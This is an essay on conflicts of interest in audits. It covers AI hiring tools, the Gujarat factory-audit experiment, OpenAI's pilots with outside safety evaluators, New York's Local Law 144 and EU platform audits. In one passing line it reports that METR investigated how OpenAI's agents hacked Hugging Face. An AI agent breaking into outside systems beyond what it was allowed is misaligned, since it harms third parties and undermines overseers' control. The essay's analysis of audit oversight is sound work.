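An outside auditor may have enough access and time to discover that an employer's ranking tool rejects too many good applicants, and still leave this out of her report. The employer usually chooses her, pays her, decides what she examines and controls who reads the result. Much of the evidence on how auditors respond to such arrangements comes from financial auditors, credit rating agencies and factory inspectors, who have long worked under similar ones.

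### Four ways to get a good report

An employer can get a favourable report without anybody lying. Suppose five auditors differ slightly on who deserves an interview, and so would estimate the tool's wrong rejections at 80, 120, 160, 200 and 260 a year. The board's limit is 100. If the employer asks for these estimates before it signs a contract, it can hire the first auditor and pass, and the other four will see that a low estimate wins work.

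Payment adds pressure on the auditor once the audit has begun. If the employer pays $50,000 for an audit and usually renews for four more years, a bad report puts $200,000 of later fees at risk. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that such sums matter. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

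The employer can also narrow the audit's scope. It might ask for an audit of the software alone, which leaves out the regional office that automatically rejects low-ranked applicants. The auditor then accurately answers a less important question.

An employer that controls publication can publish the favourable audits and withhold the rest. Suppose the tool breaks the limit, but sampling error gives each audit a 20% chance of passing it. If the employer commissions four independent audits, the chance that at least one is favourable is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

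### HireVue and pymetrics

An audit of HireVue's software for assessing video interviews shows how much scope and publication matter. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its algorithms and announced the result in January 2021. According to HireVue, the audit found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read the report, disagreed in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021). He wrote that ORCAA had examined one narrow use, and that the audit covered neither facial analysis nor predictions of employees' performance, which had drawn most of the criticism. Readers could download the report only after accepting restrictions on how they used it.

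Pymetrics, whose software scores job applicants on how they play simple games, paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit the software. Christo Wilson and colleagues described the audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). They had access to source code and concluded that the software enforced the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. They didn't test whether people who do well at the games also do well at the job.

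The pymetrics audit was better because the researchers published their method and its limits, so readers could see what it left out. But several of the paper's co-authors worked for pymetrics, and a company that expected to fail the four-fifths test would probably not have asked the researchers to audit it. In both cases, the vendor's choice of question strongly influenced how reassuring the answer could be, though neither case shows that an auditor hid anything.

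### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain heavily polluting factories there have had to submit an audit every year. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

The formal rules for auditors were strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Yet factories could often buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

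Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were due for this type of audit. They randomly placed 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't choose another.
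- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

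Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. In that sample, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than much lower readings would have. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of about 80%.

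Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully at factories that did not choose or pay them than at factories that did, so the improvement does not depend on the new system having attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

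The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could still accept bribes, and even with checks, a reputation for leniency would help auditors get rehired unless they were assigned at random. The researchers also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

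The conflict of interest probably carries over to AI, since nothing about it is specific to pollution. The remedy is harder to transfer, because two engineers who sample the same wastewater should get similar numbers, whereas two auditors can disagree in good faith about who deserved an interview. Backchecks would therefore work best on the parts of an AI audit that someone can repeat, such as resubmitting the same CVs or rereading the same 400 applications without seeing the rankings.

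Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and the regulator could close a factory or have its electricity cut off. A company whose audit is voluntary can avoid a strict auditor by declining the audit. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, but very few organisations can audit the most capable AI models, so random assignment among them would change less.

### Supply-chain auditors

Clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for problems such as child labour and blocked fire exits. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, and when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before. All-male teams and teams with less experience or training also reported fewer violations.

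This study covers far more audits than the one in Gujarat but gives weaker evidence of cause. Nobody assigned payment at random, so suppliers that paid for their own audits may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers also had no second team to count the violations the first one missed.

The results on payment and training fit AI well, because an inexperienced auditor may not know which logs to ask for. The result on repeat visits is harder to apply, because replacing the auditor every year would limit how friendly she becomes with the recruiters, but each new auditor would have to learn a complicated system from the beginning. Rotating one member of the team at a time might be a sensible compromise. It is unclear whether the finding on all-male teams applies to software. A team's gender mix might matter for interviews, if some employees speak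 more freely to a woman, but probably not for an automated test.

### OpenAI, METR and three dismissals

Auditors also depend on employees who will talk to them. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, Tomek Korbak was its technical contact at OpenAI. OpenAI later dismissed him along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the company's investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. The dismissals became public on 1 October 2026, about a month after METR's report.

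OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR.

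Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a longer defence in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They write that Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Balesni had been discussing with outsiders how AI companies could preserve the ability to monitor their models, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case concerned an executive's email. They write that she had been given access to it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, they write, she told the executive within minutes.

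Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the letter is the researchers' own defence. Both accounts may be partly true. If the rules really were changing week by week, Korbak could have believed he was following them while OpenAI concluded that he wasn't.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make OpenAI's staff more guarded with auditors, since employees who don't know which conduct got a colleague dismissed may decide to say as little as possible. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would take little effort and would help even if the company was right to dismiss all three.

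The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to give auditors less access. On 12 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

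Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no fee. Even so, OpenAI keeps some influence over its work:

| | Ordinary audit of a ranking tool | New system in Gujarat | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer | Researchers, by lottery | OpenAI and Transluce agree, and OpenAI approves each assessor |
| Who pays | The employer | A central pool | Nobody pays Transluce a fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
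| Who sets the scope | The employer | The audit regulations | The two agree, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Who controls the report | The employer | The auditor sends it to the regulator | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions and bar results on internal-only models |

An assessor that takes no money can still want OpenAI to invite it back. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, which OpenAI could refuse if the findings angered it. But Transluce can publicly report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions, and it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

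According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits of its work. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms, which also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The prospect of such a sale could influence an assessor far more than a fee.

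Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor in the pilots could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The pilots give outsiders access that few have had, but OpenAI offered it without being legally required to and can withdraw it.

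### Licences and professional bodies

One proposed remedy is to turn AI auditing into a profession, with training, exams, a code of conduct and a body that can expel members. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, standards or training. They agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should certify auditors. *Going pro?* warns that certification is "not a silver bullet" but recommends offering it in separate tracks, since an auditor of bank software needs different skills from an auditor of social media.

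The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) took a voluntary approach. It planned to bring together organisations to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession, and announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. A voluntary code is cheap and quick to change, but an auditor who finds it inconvenient can ignore it. Compulsory licences would be harder to ignore, but they would cost small firms money and might keep out good researchers who lack the required qualifications.

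Licences mostly improve competence. Gujarat's auditors had degrees and certificates, yet 29% of their audits under the old system falsely reported compliance. A licence makes an auditor more honest only if she might lose it. Suppose a favourable report protects her $200,000 in later fees, and somebody rechecks one audit in five and always catches a false one. She comes out ahead by lying unless getting caught costs her more than $200,000 ÷ 0.2, or $1 million. Losing her career might cost that much, but a reprimand wouldn't. If the company she audits had no say in whether she got her next job, a lenient report would protect no fees, and a much smaller penalty would deter her from lying.

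### A board for audit standards

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed audit standards for AI are harmful because they multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. For example, auditors of GPT-3.5 had no reason to test whether it could carry out long plans until 2023, when programs such as AutoGPT linked several copies of a model to do so. The paper proposes a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods and require auditors to examine how a company develops AI as well as the finished model.

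A board could make it harder for a company to shop for an easy audit, because every auditor would have to use the same current method. The employer whose five auditors disagreed about who deserved an interview would gain less by choosing among them. But companies would have to keep up with changing rules, and results from different years would be harder to compare. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge the risk that industry captures the board, as critics say has happened with Europe's standards committee. And if the board only writes methods, the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. To change that, the board would need powers over audit firms similar to those held by the American accounting oversight board created after Enron.

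### Assigning auditors and pooling the money

Gujarat's system addresses the conflict of interest most directly, but someone has to run it and pay for it. The fixed fee was almost double what factories had been paying, and the researchers raised the money for the study. A permanent scheme for auditing hiring tools could charge every employer that uses one and let a regulator assign the auditors. Backchecks needn't add much work. If rereading 400 applications takes 33 hours, backchecking one audit in five adds an average of about seven hours per audit.

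The larger drawbacks are less visible. An assigned auditor may know little about the employer's industry, and a regulator that assigns auditors badly, or favours its friends, would create a new conflict of interest. The employer also has to let in an auditor it didn't choose, so the scheme needs a law to require this.

Developers of the most capable AI could voluntarily pool money to pay for audits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers. Auditors would then depend less on payment from the particular company they audit. But the developers as a group would still be paying, and they might prefer assessors who don't embarrass any of them. Independent trustees with guaranteed money for several years would help reduce that pressure.

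A cheaper reform is to pay the auditor in full before the audit starts. Duflo and colleagues mention that New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies in 2008 that required payment in advance. This stops a client from withholding the fee after a bad result, but the client can still hire a different auditor the next year.

### Publication and uninvited auditors

Mandatory publication would stop companies from hiding unfavourable audits. Manheim and colleagues point to American drug inspections, whose results are public. For the rule to work, companies should have to register each audit before it begins. Otherwise a company could commission four audits, stop the three that were going badly and publish the fourth as the only one it completed.

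Publishing a report can also cause harm by revealing trade secrets or security weaknesses. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is reasonable for a flaw that hackers could exploit, but it needs a deadline, or a company could delay an embarrassing report indefinitely.

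An uninvited auditor doesn't depend on the company for fees. She might create accounts with invented CVs to compare how a hiring website treats men and women. But the company can close her accounts or threaten to sue her for breaking its terms of use. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), ask AI companies to promise not to do either to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws. The companies would then have to distinguish honest researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers, which takes staff and sometimes judgement. Uninvited auditors also can't see the employer's logs, so their work complements an audit with inside access but can't replace it.

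### Grading independence

Auditors usually describe themselves as independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander would have them publish three grades from 0 to 3. One covers who controls the auditor, and another covers who could have tampered with the evidence:

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team reviews its own work | The AI system's own account of what it did |
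| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line does the audit | Logs that the provider could alter |
| 2 | The audited company pays a separate organisation | Records that would reveal any later tampering |
| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | Records made in a protected computing environment, so that nobody could fabricate them first |

The third grade matters when auditors use AI themselves. If the auditor's software runs on the same model as the system she is auditing, both may have the same blind spots. Suppose each misses a certain kind of fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation ρ, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then:

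chance that both miss it = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two auditors each miss 20% of faults, the share that both miss is 4% when their errors are unrelated, 12% when the correlation is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1. Hiring more auditors with the same model helps little. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, *n* such auditors provide the equivalent of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors provide about 1.8, and no number of auditors provides more than two.

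An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit by a careful auditor whom the employer doesn't pay would still get a 1 if it relied on logs the provider could have edited. Ghanem and Al-Bander rate most third-party audits of algorithms today at 2 for control.

The scheme is designed for AI agents, and its designers consider a conventional audit sufficient for a tool that only scores applications for a human. But the control grade would suit any audit, including one of a hiring tool, and is easy to print on the first page. Someone still has to check the claimed grade, and a high grade doesn't show that the auditor asked the right questions.

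Disclosure also does not change the incentives. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all knew that factories paid for their own audits and agreed that the results were unreliable. Auditors kept reporting false readings until someone other than the factories chose them, paid them and checked their work.

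## Audits required by law: hiring tools and online platforms

Like Gujarat's factories, some companies that use AI are legally required to have audits. New York City requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools, and the EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. New York City's regulator did little to enforce its law for the first two years, while the EU's regulator was investigating platforms before their auditors had finished the first reports.

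### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, published two drafts of the detailed rules and held a public hearing on each before adopting a final version (DCWP, 2023).

New York City's AI hiring law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

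An employer has to offer an alternative selection process only if another law requires one, for instance for a disabled applicant, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of the law's first months. Anyone else who dislikes the tool can only decline to apply. DLA Piper also describes a right to "opt out" by asking for a different process, which is more than the law gives applicants.

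Each violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day. The law doesn't specify whether each applicant, job advert or tool counts as a separate violation, and it doesn't give applicants a right to sue.

Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. An employer can publish figures showing that its tool selects women half as often as men and still comply with the law, although someone might use the figures in a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. In ISO/IEC's terms, a New York "bias audit" is therefore closer to a published measurement than to an audit.

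### The employer decides whether the law applies

A tool falls under the law only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Whether an employer needs an audit therefore depends on how it uses the software, so two employers with the same tool may have different obligations.

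Suppose the employer with 20,000 applicants says that its recruiters give the ranking and the CV equal weight, which would mean it needs no audit. Recruiters who override the ranking for only 0.2% of the people it ranks low are probably giving it more weight than anything else. The employer's logs could help show how much weight the ranking gets, but applicants can't see them, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge the employer's claim.

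The definition was contested from the start. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) studied the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

### The impact ratio

The main number in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 1,000 white applicants and 8 of 60 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 13.3%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 13.3 ÷ 20, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this is a rule of thumb, and a low ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

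Eight people is not many. If the tool had selected two more Black applicants, the ratio would have been 0.83 and nobody would have worried. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty on the logarithm of the ratio:

ln(0.67) ± 1.96 × √(1/8 − 1/60 + 1/200 − 1/1,000)

The square root is about 0.34, so the 95% confidence interval for the logarithm runs from roughly −1.06 to 0.25. Exponentiating these limits gives an interval of about 0.35 to 1.29 for the ratio. The same data could come from a tool that selects Black applicants about a third as often as white applicants, or from one that selects them more often.

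The city's rules let auditors leave out small groups, defined as those that make up less than 2% of the data. This is a poor test, because the uncertainty depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the total. The 60 Black applicants are almost 6% of 1,060, so the auditor has to report their ratio even though it is very uncertain. But among 20,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 399. If the tool selected 53 of them, compared with 3,000 of 15,000 in the largest group, the ratio would be 0.66 with an interval from 0.52 to 0.86. Chance alone would be unlikely to explain that gap, yet the auditor could leave it out of the published summary. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

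For tools that score applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, which may have little to do with who gets an interview. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and 5,000 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if recruiters interview only the top 4,000, and 2,600 of those are men, then 26% of men and 14% of women get interviews, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

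### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio does not measure whether a tool picks people who can do the job. A program that selected applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group. A tool that makes few mistakes, and equally few for each group, can still have a low ratio, like the 0.53 in Napolitano's example of blue and red shoes. An employer who looked only at the ratio might replace the accurate tool with the random one.

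Local Law 144 requires audits to report results only by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. An employer whose tool marks down older or disabled applicants can therefore publish an audit with excellent ratios without testing for age or disability bias.

Many applicants also don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined were missing this information for some people. The researchers calculated how much difference it could make. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants gave no information, then the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

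*s*/(*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*)

Suppose the tool selected 8 of the 60 applicants known to belong to a group, and there are 40 more applicants whose group is unknown. If all 40 belong to the group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 8%, if the tool rejected them all, to 48%, if it selected them all. Compared with a rate of 20% for white applicants, the ratio could be anything from 0.4 to 2.4.

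On this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The second figure is more realistic, although people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who do.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

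Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers comply. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list based mainly on companies that had hired Cornell graduates.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
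|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may use no such tool, some may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs, and some may have posted an audit that was too hard for the students to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are violating the law. They emailed the employers to check, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York.

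The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students didn't apply for any of them, so they couldn't see notices that employers send after someone applies. Still, the students found the search slow and frustrating. They had training that ordinary applicants lack, so few applicants will find an audit that the students couldn't find in half an hour.

### Do employers hide bad audits?

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine (2.3%) were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Groves and colleagues interviewed people who work in the audit industry, and according to Wright and colleagues, these interviewees said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

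The two figures count different things, so they can differ even without selective publication. A full audit can report 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for the combinations. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one in 53% of a larger set of published audits, close to what the auditors described.

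The low share of bad ratios is therefore weak evidence that employers hide bad audits. The auditors' direct testimony is better evidence, though it doesn't show how common the practice is. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, but couldn't establish why.

Employers with bad audit results have a motive not to publish them. The highest fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost more. A lawyer might reasonably advise such an employer to withhold the audit and risk the fine.

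### Inside the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one.

Three-quarters of the reports used data on real applicants. Another 16% used "test data", which the rules allow when there isn't enough real data. In some of these audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores are on average the same for every group, so such an audit would give a good result whatever the tool does.

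Audits that used real data had problems too. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports posted by different companies, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. Cen and Alur point out that the auditor can also leave out certain periods if the report discloses this. A company could therefore have a clean audit even if it made unusually biased decisions during the omitted months.

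Some reports didn't even meet the formal requirements. The law requires the date when the employer first used the tool, but the researchers couldn't find this date for 86% of the audits. Although audits are due every year, they found a 2024 successor to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) earn money from the law but still see weaknesses in it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* describes how they built software that helps employers comply, and it lists data reliability and the range of groups covered among the problems other cities should fix.

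### One violation or seventeen

DiNapoli, the state comptroller, examined how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, he called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication, as Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. A full investigation might not confirm all 17 violations, and several may come from one company, but the gap is still large for two teams with the same documents.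 The department had a workbook for such reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology office, though it could have.

All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits. The department therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply, and it could learn nothing from the review about companies that had published no audit.

For those, the department relied on complaints. The comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's public hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer. The department's commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. Few complaints would be expected when applicants don't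 know that software ranked them and most calls don't reach the department.

Mayuga also gave reasons for the weak enforcement. The department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources from the city for this law, and took an "education-first approach". These are fair criticisms of the city, which gave a difficult law to an agency that usually deals with shops and wages.

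Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report the comptroller's view that it may do so but rarely does. The comptroller's view is more plausible, because nothing stops an official from reading employers' websites without waiting for a complaint. The department said it relied on complaints because it lacked resources.

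DCWP agreed to carry out ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint procedures, better reviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Even if DCWP keeps its promises, an employer that publishes nothing and attracts no complaint faces little risk of enforcement.

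### New York in 2026

Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that he now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

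So far the department's best-known cases have been about matters other than hiring tools. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms, one of which agreed to reinstate as many as 10,000 workers. The department also won a judgment for over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees. It may have chosen these targets partly because an illegal fee is much easier to prove than a recruiter's undue reliance on a ranking.

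In *Remarks as Prepared*, a speech at Berkeley in April, Levine (2026) rejected the idea that disclosure can correct large imbalances of power and called for "clear, enforceable rules" such as a minimum wage. His argument applies well to Local Law 144, which relies on applicants to find an audit, understand it and apply elsewhere.

Wright and colleagues similarly suggest a minimum impact ratio, even if the number is arbitrary. With small groups, however, a strict floor of 0.8 would penalize employers for chance results, as in the example of 8 selected applicants out of 60. A regulator could require action only when the whole confidence interval is below the floor, or combine several years of data. Employers might also meet the floor by adjusting scores without making the tool better at finding good applicants.

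New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, which include Local Law 144.

### Auditing the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. They have to assess the risks their services pose to society, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit every year.

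Article 37 demands much more of auditors than New York does. They have to judge whether the platform complies with its duties under the Act with "a reasonable level of assurance", as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes. This is the higher of the accountants' two levels. A draft of the European Commission's detailed rules also required auditors to consider three kinds of risk, according to *Addressing the regulatory gap*. Inherent risk is the chance that a platform would breach a duty without any safeguards. Control risk is the chance that its own checks would miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would miss it too. Financial auditors traditionally multiply the three:

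chance of an undetected breach = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

If inherent risk is 50%, control risk 20% and detection risk 10%, audit risk is 1%. If the platform's own checks are poor and control risk is 80%, audit risk rises to 4%. The auditor then has to test enough to cut detection risk to 2.5% to bring audit risk back to 1%. The percentages are always rough guesses, but under the formula an auditor has to test more where the company's own checks are weak.

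Some duties are easy to test. For example, platforms must offer users at least one way to see recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling, and an auditor can open an account and try it. It is much harder to judge whether a platform has done enough about the effect of its recommendations on teenagers' mental health.

The auditor's opinion on compliance must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe, according to the text of Article 37 in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The Act lets a platform decline a recommendation if it gives its reasons and explains what it will do instead, although *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes the platform as obliged to carry out the recommendations. New York requires far less of an employer with a bad ratio.

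Platforms published the first audits in late 2024. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also cites EY's reports on Google Search and Pinterest, and the Pinterest report has redactions. These accounting firms know how to collect evidence for a reasonable level of assurance, but they depend on fees from the platforms they audit.

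### When the regulator doesn't wait for the audit

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, about seven months before the date of KPMG's report. In May 2025 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's public archive of adverts broke the Act. That December it accepted TikTok's binding commitments to improve the archive and fined X €120 million, partly over X's archive of adverts.

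The case against TikTok came before the audit, so the audit can't have prompted it. A favourable opinion from KPMG on the archive would not necessarily have been wrong, since the auditor and the Commission looked at different periods and TikTok could have changed the archive in between. A fair comparison has to match both the duty and the dates, and audit reports must state the period they cover. But a platform's auditor knows that officials may examine the same duty and publish a different conclusion, which New York's auditors had little reason to expect before the comptroller's report.

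| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers that decide their tool is covered | Platforms and search engines that the Commission has named |
| What the auditor reports | Selection rates and impact ratios, with no pass mark | An opinion on whether the platform complies |
| After a bad result | The employer has to publish it | The platform has to act on the recommendations or explain why not |
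| Who follows up | A city department, mostly after complaints | The Commission, which can demand documents and impose fines |

Much of the difference comes from the first row. Null compliance can't arise under a system where the Commission formally designates each platform. Nobody has to guess whether TikTok needs an audit, and a missing report would be an obvious breach.

The EU also has an easier job because it supervises a few dozen very large, well-known services with their own lawyers and engineers, whereas New York has a vast number of employers, most of them obscure. An active regulator can investigate the platforms one at a time, but it couldn't investigate every company that ranks applicants. The Commission's cases are evidence that it is an active regulator, but not that the audits have made any platform safer.

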